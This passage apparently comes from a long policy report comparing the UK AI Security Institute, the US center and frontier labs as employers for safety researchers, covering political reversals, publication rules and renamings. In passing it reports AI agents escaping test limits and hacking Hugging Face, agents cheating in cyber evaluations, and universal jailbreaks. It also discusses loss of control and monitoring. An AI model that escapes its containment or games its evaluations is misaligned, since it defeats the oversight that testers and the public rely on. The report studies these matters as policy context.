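The incident also reflects badly on the institute, because its researchers exposed outsiders to the danger they were supposed to measure. AISI publicly disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and investigated the model's behaviour with Anthropic. A recruit who tests models without their normal safeguards has to take containment as seriously as measurement.

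### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's work reached other governments before the Prime Minister mentioned it in speeches. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in its tests to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Within three months AISI had announced a partnership with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany. The value of these agreements depends on whether the partners later share tests or adopt the same standards.

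In the clearest case of direct access to a head of government, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

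Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were highly uncertain about this but said the consequences could be significant. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems.

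The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister, and then had the letter published. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham finishes the first quotation and then adds that self-improvement "would appear" to have come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times attributes that phrase to the letter, but in the transcript it is Burnham's own comment. Researchers who advise ministers can expect them to drop some of the caution, even when they quote the advice accurately.

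Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

1. People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the labs.
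4. Developers must build AI for good uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office linked the speech to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He suspected AI tools had enabled the attack.

Not all of this was due to the letter. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the Budget had already provided £500m for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter arrived. He told the committee that people in the labs were worried too and thought governments needed to intervene.

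The letter probably affected the timing and wording more than the direction. It may also have made the warning easier to believe, because AISI's directors have no product to protect, whereas a company that calls for rules may be trying to burden its competitors. AISI's researchers gave the warning its authority, but much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside the labs, so lab employees and assessors with deep access may have supplied some of the facts behind the warning.

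In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* and wrote that it had raised eyebrows around the world. Krasodomski (2026) thinks, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs the United States and China to take part. Burnham's plan has no force until both countries take part. Within a week, his own Business Secretary had rejected a general law on testing.

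Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked whether labs would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that his proposals drew on direct conversations with the leading labs, including Anthropic, but he cited no commitment from them in that answer. The episode is good evidence that AISI can get a prime minister's attention, but so far weak evidence that this changes what labs do.

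### What researchers may publish

Institute staff and lab staff both need permission to publish, but for different reasons. AISI's researchers are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. The rules also require them to get approval for public statements that draw on their official experience. They must stay politically impartial, so a researcher who thinks the government's AI policy is reckless can tell ministers but can't campaign against it.

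| | AISI | US center | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a paper | The institute | NIST, through internal review | The company |
| Main legal limits | Civil Service Code; Official Secrets Act | Secrecy laws; Trade Secrets Act | Employment contract; trade secret law |
| Secrets of the labs | Confidential | Confidential | The company may publish its own |
| Public right to request documents | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, with exemptions | No general right |
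| Public criticism of the employer's policy | Severely limited | Limited for anyone who speaks officially | Depends on the contract and the company |

British and American officials cannot freely share what a lab tells them in confidence. Freedom of information laws in both countries exempt national security information and commercial secrets, so an outsider who requests a full evaluation of an unreleased model is likely to receive little of it. Researchers can publish a general method more easily than a detailed account of one company's weaknesses.

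The AI Security Institute (AISI) also keeps some work secret for safety reasons. In its research agenda, it stated that it could not publish its full methods and aims, and it left out the details of its work on dual-use science, which is research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Its biology researchers can still publish some work. On 26 October 2026, AISI released two biology studies. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective, although further training might restore what the filtering had removed. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions.

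The rules also allow personal opinions, and Irving and Bloom both wrote frankly about AISI while they worked there. Parliament has sometimes found the institute less forthcoming. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week. Researchers at the US center face a further problem, because some safety assessments there are no longer made public.

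Labs can be more open about their own models than any institute can, because they don't need anyone else's permission to publish training details, internal incidents or unflattering test results. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish some of each. But a lab's managers can block publication for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and had made it harder to publish work that might help competitors or embarrass the company.

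Former employees have faced restrictions too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists exposed them. California's SB 53 now protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it does not give them a right to publish their research.

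A researcher's choice should depend on what they want to publish. Someone who studies how one lab trains its models is more likely to get permission to publish from that lab than from an institute that holds the information in confidence. Comparisons between companies and research on harms that would embarrass an employer are easier to publish from an institute. Someone who mainly wants to argue in public for a pause or a new law would be uncomfortable in either job and might prefer a non-profit.

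### Does testing mainly help labs look responsible?

Critics can accept that institutes find real flaws and still think the arrangement helps labs too much. When a lab announces that a government institute has tested its new model, customers and politicians assume the model is safe, although the institute has approved nothing. The lab gets this benefit whatever the results, and it still decides when to release the model. Reassured politicians may also postpone the laws that would give the institute real power.

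Making tests compulsory would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require the US center to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore restrain labs only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up. If five labs each released a model every two months, the center would have to finish 30 evaluations a year. An overworked center might issue shallow evaluations in the government's name.

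The documented fixes partly answer this objection, because a test that leads a lab to fix a dangerous flaw does some good even if the lab also advertises the testing. AISI also publishes results that are bad for labs, including cheating in its cyber tests and universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a lab that wanted only good publicity could find a less demanding evaluator.

AISI's tests also don't seem to have made Parliament complacent. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ministers. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether labs' voluntary commitments were still enough and how confident ministers were in developers' own testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as demands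 for regulation grew. Public testing has not prevented those demands, and its results have probably encouraged some of them.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests weakens both sides of this argument. If AISI's name were worth a great deal to labs, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for its tests. The release suggests that the credibility is worth less than critics fear, at least compared with the wishes of the US government, and that AISI cannot put much pressure on a lab by withholding its name.

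The objection is strongest for routine testing, where a recruit runs a standard set of tasks, the lab mentions the result and nothing changes. It is weak for a researcher who discovers a new type of attack or measures something no company wants to publish. Institutes could reduce the problem by stating with each result what they asked the lab to change and whether the lab did so. AISI came close to this with GPT-5.5 when it disclosed that it had not been able to verify the final safeguards, so readers knew that the government had tested the model but could not vouch for the version they were using.

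## Exposure to political reversal

An institute's exposure to political reversal is the chance that a political decision removes its leaders, funding, independence or ability to publish. AISI's letter became public because the Prime Minister wanted people to read it. Another prime minister could have kept it private, replaced the people who wrote it or cut their budget.

Political reversal can harm researchers even if their institute survives. An institute without a settled leader struggles to hire, start long projects or negotiate access with labs, and one that loses money has to lay people off. If outside officials decide what an institute tests or how it words its conclusions, sound research may never reach the people who could use it. A ban on publishing keeps that research from other labs and governments. The survival of both institutes since 2023 therefore does not mean that every project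 in them was safe.

### The US center under Trump

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had given the American institute much of its early work. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month, and no institute staff joined the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris.

NIST then cut jobs. Press reports in February suggested that the agency would dismiss almost 500 probationary employees, who are new to their posts and easier to fire. This alarmed staff at the institute, nearly all of whom were recent hires. In March NIST dismissed 73 people, far fewer than staff had feared, though others across the agency accepted offers to resign.

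The center survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement, as MeriTalk notes. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave it a long list of new tasks. IFP estimates that the tasks related to AI readiness alone would require at least $84m a year.

The change of president did the least damage to the center's basic funding, which stayed at $10m a year. Some estimates are higher because, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center also received a $10m loan from a federal technology fund. The loan is split over two years and brings the center's 2026 budget to about $15m. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of that budget unless Congress replaces the money, so the loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

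The center's leadership has been much less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic. Earlier that year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dismissal suggests that technical experience at a lab can count against a candidate if the president is in a dispute with that lab.

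Chris Fall took over, then resigned about three months later, on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, treated this as a second removal by the White House (Khanna, 2026). The evidence for that is weak, since The Hill reported that the post was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well and still held both jobs in November, according to ABC News.

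Even when it had a director, the center had little say in the biggest decision of the year. It appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the administration blocked them in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But Transformer describes the block as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results seem to have mattered little. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, and did not name the center among the agencies involved. After the decision on Anthropic's models, this omission looks like part of a pattern, though it would mean little on its own because other agencies are also suited to cyber defence.

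### The pause in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The officials feared that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order had simply given the center's work to a new group.

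The security concern is reasonable, since a detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker. But AISI publishes findings about the same abilities without the dangerous details, so security is a better reason to edit the reports than to withhold them.

The first questions from Congress came on 30 June, earlier than the August date ABC News gives, and from the president's own party. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking them to let the center publish as much as possible. He pointed out that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna wrote on 13 August and asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause by 1 September. On 3 September,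 Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid criticism that they revealed very little about how they test frontier models.

By then the center was publishing again, at least in part. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST (2026)), about five weeks after news of the pause. Later that month it published its joint tests with AISI in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It then published an item on GLM-5.3 and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Budd had based his argument mainly on the value of reports on Chinese models, and the center published one 17 days after his letter. The letter may have helped, but officials had described the pause as temporary from the start.

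The center's publications still lack findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing them, although the president's own AI Action Plan had asked for such work. Even research that an administration has requested can go unpublished a year later.

The other gap is in published assessments of American models. Every model named in the center's recent assessments on NIST's news page is Chinese. The last public test of an American model before release appears to date from the Biden administration, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute, so the June order did not cause the gap, and fully lifting the order might not close it. Someone who joins the center can expect to publish methods and reports on Chinese models, but can't count on publishing what they learn about models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

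### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

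Critics worry that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. This worry should be taken seriously because the officials who moved would report to Cairncross. He had already helped order the pause in their center's publications, and his office had asked American labs to hold new models back from AISI, the center's closest partner.

Supporters expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The events of June support this, since the center had tested the blocked models and hardly anyone seems to have used the results. Kratsios also told a House committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI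 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Both sides may be right, because a center can gain influence over the president's decisions while losing the freedom to publish or disagree. The move might appeal to a researcher who wants to brief decision-makers in private, but it should worry one who wants outsiders to check the results. A next presidential budget request well above $10m would support the hopeful view, as would the appointment of a permanent director with technical experience.

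The change may also be smaller than it sounds. According to the official account in The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost the job. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center when it paused the reports.

Influence that depends on particular officials can disappear when they leave. David Sacks stepped down as White House AI czar in March, and nobody replaced him until October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months before she stopped being chief of staff. Anyone at the center who had spent the summer earning her trust would have had to start again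 with someone else.

The center has lost leaders and influence since 2025, but its technical work has largely continued. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since its creation, and many people in Washington considered its staff among the strongest technical talent there.

### Britain's steadier record

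AISI has operated under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning the July 2024 election, and Andy Burnham kept it when he took over from Starmer in 2026. The change from Sunak to Starmer is the most informative, because a new party could easily have dropped its predecessor's project.

Within a month of taking office, Starmer's Labour government shelved £1.3bn of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including £800m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said the previous government had never set the money aside. Labour revived the Edinburgh project the following year, but a researcher whose plans depended on it would have been set back by the change of government even though AISI survived.

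AISI's leaders have also changed several times. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung stepped back a year later for personal reasons. In the Cabinet Office announcement, Burnham credited her with making Britain better prepared for AI and said he was delighted that she would continue to work with the government.

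De Zoete advised Sunak on AI when the Conservatives were setting up the institute, and he now leads it under a Labour prime minister. In Washington, by contrast, Burns's time as director of the center ended in less than a week, apparently because of a past job at a politically disfavored company.

HM Treasury did not say how many years the additional £120m it announced for AISI in October 2026 would cover, although its list of measures gives an annual figure for research on how AI will affect jobs. The money would almost triple AISI's £66m annual budget if spent in a single year, but would raise it by about 60% if spread over three years and by 36% over five. A researcher considering a long project has reason to ask about the period, because a large sum in one year can pay for computing but not for a permanent team.

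AISI's worst setback of 2026 was losing access to new American models in September. That reversal came from Washington, and British political support cannot prevent others like it.

### What explains the difference

AISI has no more legal independence than the US center, and British ministers could stop it from publishing or move its directors. So far they have chosen not to, which suggests that the difference between the two comes more from political incentives and customs than from legal design.

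One incentive for Britain to keep AISI is the influence it brings. Britain has only one sizable frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and an American company owns it. Without an institute that labs and other governments respect, a British prime minister would have much less to offer in international talks about AI. An American president has several leading labs at home and large intelligence agencies that can test models themselves. The White House therefore loses less by ignoring its own center, and other agencies have reason to compete for the center's work.

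A new American president replaces about 4,000 political appointees, whereas British ministers bring in far fewer advisers and most officials stay when the government changes. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer, so it can lose a director or a few senior people more easily. If the center has about 40 employees, moving three senior officials to the White House would remove a large part of its leadership.

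The American center was also unlucky that the administration was feuding with the lab that had employed Burns and that a powerful cyber office wanted control of testing. No British prime minister since 2023 has been hostile to AISI, so nobody knows how it would cope with one who was. The two countries differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing their institutes cannot show which explanation matters most.

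Three years is also too short to estimate the risk of closure well. Even with a 20% chance of closure every year, AISI would have had about an even chance of lasting that long (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In the earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, the institute needed a 94% chance of survival to be a better choice than a lab programme that was certain to last. For a two-year project, that means a risk of no more than about 3% a year. AISI's record is consistent with an annual risk of 3% or 20%, so a researcher has to rely more on judgement about British politics than on that record.

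Some risks have more predictable dates. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August that year. A two-year project that starts now should finish before either. But Burns lost the job in the middle of a presidential term, so political changes could still disrupt the project between elections.

### Reversals inside labs

Labs can cancel safety programmes without an election. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

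The four-year promise gave the team less security than AISI's staff got from an ordinary government budget. But the research continued. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work. A researcher who loses a programme at one lab can often continue it at a competitor. A member of AISI's staff could also move to a lab, but would give up the institute's comparisons between companies and its direct access to ministers.

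In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team of about seven people, less than a year and a half after creating it. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and gave the members other jobs. The team mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so the loss to technical research was probably small.

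Anthropic made a decision that same month with larger consequences for safety researchers. It dropped the commitment in its 2023 responsible scaling policy not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures, saying that stopping alone would not help while competitors carried on. In the new version, it instead promised regular risk reports and public safety goals. Under the old policy, researchers who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could point to a written promise to stop. They can still publish the same result and argue for a pause, but the company has not committed to pausing.

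Company structures designed to prevent such reversals have a mixed record. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had legal control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Legal control had not been enough for the board to enforce its decision against opposition from staff and investors.

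Labs are exposed to politics as well. Anthropic's staff worked through the supply chain designation, the June block and the White House's request about British testing in one year. The company could afford to keep paying its safety researchers, but these disputes took up managers' attention and affected which outsiders could test its models. A researcher who left the US center for Anthropic to get away from the administration would still be affected by its decisions.

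Commercial pressure on a lab is constant and grows when a competitor releases a better model, while political pressure on an institute can be absent for years and then arrive within a week. Research that pays for itself is probably more secure at a lab, which has a commercial reason to continue it. For research that a company would find expensive or embarrassing, AISI's record since 2023 looks at least as good as OpenAI's, but the US center's looks worse.

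### Possible protections

| Protection | What it makes harder | What a hostile government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Closing the institute by order | Leave it without a director or an audience |
| Multi-year money | A sudden cut | Redirect the work, or wait for the next budget |
| Arm's-length status | Dismissing leaders and changing findings | Ignore the institute |
| Support across parties | Reversal after an election | Act against it anyway between elections |

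Transformer argues that writing the US center into law, as Obernolte's bill would, could shield it from political influence and help it attract talent. It would also make the center harder to abolish. But the White House removed a director and paused reports without abolishing the center, and an ordinary founding statute would not have prevented either action. In 2025 the same administration also shut down the US Agency for International Development, even though Congress had established it in law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the gutting of agencies as one reason to distrust the administration's ability to oversee AI.

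A statute protects an institute better when it covers the specific things a government might take away. One example is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the effects of the government's tax and spending plans. By law it must publish its forecasts, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. If AISI had similar rules, a minister could not quietly replace its director after an unwelcome finding or keep the finding secret without a legal reason.

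The OBR also shows how a government can get around such rules. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without asking the office for a forecast. The OBR had offered one but could not publish it uninvited. The price of government debt fell sharply, partly because investors had no independent forecast, and the government abandoned most of the plan within weeks. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the office can publish its own assessment of large measures. An AI institute with the same power could report on a dangerous model even if ministers chose not to ask. Ministers could ignore its report more easily, though, because doing so would not raise the government's borrowing costs.

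Arm's-length status has a disadvantage for a body that works mainly by persuasion. AISI's place in the Cabinet Office probably helped its directors to brief Burnham, and a more distant institute might have to work harder for his attention. Judging by the OBR, a legally independent body can still be hard for ministers to ignore, but only if the law gives it a regular role in their decisions.

Multi-year funding helps an institute plan and hire even when its budget isn't under threat. AISI is better off in this respect than the US center, which relies on annual decisions by Congress and a temporary loan. But AISI's advantage depends on the conditional promise of 2023, and a future government could decide that the institute no longer needs the money.

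In the United States, support from both parties is already strong. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously, and Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both objected to the limits on publication. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans. This support may explain why the center has kept its funding. It did not protect Burns or prevent the pause in publication, because the White House needed no vote for either action. In Britain, prime ministers have shared in the agreement between parties, which has protected AISI better than any rule, but this protection lasts only as long as each new prime minister agrees.

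Researchers can also reduce their own exposure by staying only briefly. Kratsios told Congress that he wants talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government before they return to other work. Someone who joins for a year to build and publish a method for measuring uplift can finish before the next change of leadership makes much difference. A five-year programme on American frontier models would need a fixed budget and a right to publish, and the center has neither.

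## What changes when an institute is renamed

Somebody who joined the US center for a two-year tour of duty at the start of 2025 would have worked under three names by the end of it. The British institute has changed its name once. To judge whether a new name means new work, it helps to separate four things:

- the name;
- the mandate, meaning the tasks a government has formally given the institute;
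- the research agenda, meaning what the staff actually study;
- the published output, meaning what outsiders get to read.

An institute's name and its research can change at different speeds. A minister can rename an institute in one speech, but its staff still have projects to finish, so a paper published a month after a renaming usually reports work that began before it.

### Britain: from Safety to Security

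Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His stated reason, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, was that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing suggests that Kyle wanted a name the new American administration would like.

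DSIT (2025) published the announcement, and its text also appears in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. It also promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It dropped two topics, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

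In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Hansard, 2025).

This was only partly true. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate, and had suggested building tools to find bias in training data. The government therefore did narrow the mandate, whatever work the institute had or hadn't done on bias by then.

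| Topic in the founding paper | Since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Still a priority, with a new team for crime |
| Safeguards | Still a priority |
| Loss of control | Still a priority, and alignment and control are now research areas of their own |
| Persuasion and effects on democracy | Continues as research on "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Continues in part, as research on "societal resilience" |
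| Bias and discrimination | No longer a focus |

Alignment work has grown. In 2023 DSIT mentioned new approaches to safer AI only as one of three kinds of research the institute might pursue. The institute's May 2025 agenda, published three months after the renaming, put increasing emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment and control, as UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted. Funding for the Alignment Project also grew, from £15m at its opening, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, to £27m by February 2026.

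The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to the fund to address one of two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Researchers elsewhere would call these control and alignment. The institute has described them as security problems without changing what the researchers do.

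The evidence on whether the institute still studies social effects is mixed. The large persuasion experiment and the study of voters' political knowledge both came out after the renaming, though some of that work may have begun earlier. In February 2026 the institute announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social implications of AI voices (AI Security Institute (2026)). But grant funding has shifted toward alignment. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5m for "systemic" AI safety, meaning research on protecting society from the effects of AI. The Alignment Project is more than three times as large, although partners supplied part of its money. Social research on manipulation and resilience has survived, but a researcher who studies whether a hiring model discriminates against women no longer has an obvious team to join.

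The mission statement has changed too. In 2023 the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The mission on the institute's government web page is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks. An applicant could not tell from either version whether the institute considers itself a safety body or a security body.

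### The United States: two new names, one new mandate

The American institute's original mandate was broader than today's. When the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, its planned work included standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for emerging risks and known harms. In May 2024 the institute set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations and coordination needed for safety work.

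On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new tasks were nevertheless mostly about national security. They stressed the assessment of foreign systems, resistance to foreign regulation, and "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks.

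The word "demonstrable" matters to anyone who works on loss of control. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking by running it on a mock network, but no one can demonstrate in the same way that next year's model will deceive its developers. The best available evidence for that comes from artificial experiments that a sceptic can dismiss. The mandate does not forbid such research, and the research blog on the center's NIST page has covered agents that cheat in evaluations. But a team leader who wanted to spend a third of a small budget on deception research would struggle to justify it from the list.

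Carvao (2025), writing a month after that renaming, saw it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote instead that the "core mission" continued under a new name with support from both parties. Carvao describes the mandate and the published output more accurately. Nearly every task concerning harm to the public, as opposed to national security, disappeared from the list, and the center's recent named assessments cover only Chinese models. MacKenzie's description fits the daily work better, since the center still tests American models before release and mostly keeps the results private.

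The third name arose for reasons unrelated to the center. President Trump said in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence" from then on. A week later he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells executive agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" as far as the law permits. The official reason is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress.

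NIST complied quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on its AI work, has a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. Reuters used the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), on 12 October, so the center most likely took that name because of the order and within two weeks of it. The new name also changes "Standards and Innovation" to "Innovation and Standards", so the abbreviation still contains the letters A and I, which now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

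The mandate barely changed. NIST's current list of the center's six tasks matches the Commerce Department's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff" on standards, where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The current list still uses the name Department of Defense, which Trump has renamed the Department of War.

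An applicant could still misread the new name. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition includes programs that recommend films. Someone who joined the center hoping to work on controlling systems smarter than humans would find colleagues testing commercial chatbots and coding agents.

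A new legal definition would matter more than the new name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress. Since the center's tasks all concern "SI systems", a definition limited to the most capable models could narrow its mandate even if its list of tasks stayed the same.

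Stanciuc also notes that the order exempts existing contracts and grants, so a research partnership can continue after the terminology changes. One partnership has continued through two such changes. In February 2025, under its original name, the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, which appeared in October 2026. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous, and how often they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

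The government chose chemistry because of its own national security priorities. The partnership is good evidence that technical work can continue through political changes. But every version of the mandate has favoured this kind of work, so the partnership gives little evidence of how a project on bias or deception would have fared.

The center may soon have a fourth name. According to Roll Call, a bill that the House science committee approved in June would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would bring back the initials CAISI. Congress can put "AI" back in the name because the order does not apply to statutes. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has guaranteed that from next year Congress will not use "SI" for AI in general, Giella reports.

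The international network of institutes also dropped "Safety" from its name in December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members had already run joint tests under the old name, so the new one describes their common work quite accurately. It also lets governments cooperate on methods without agreeing about which risks are serious. That may be an advantage for a researcher who wants shared methods, but one who hoped the network would press governments to deal with loss of control has less reason to expect that it will.

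### Does a security label protect the work or narrow it?

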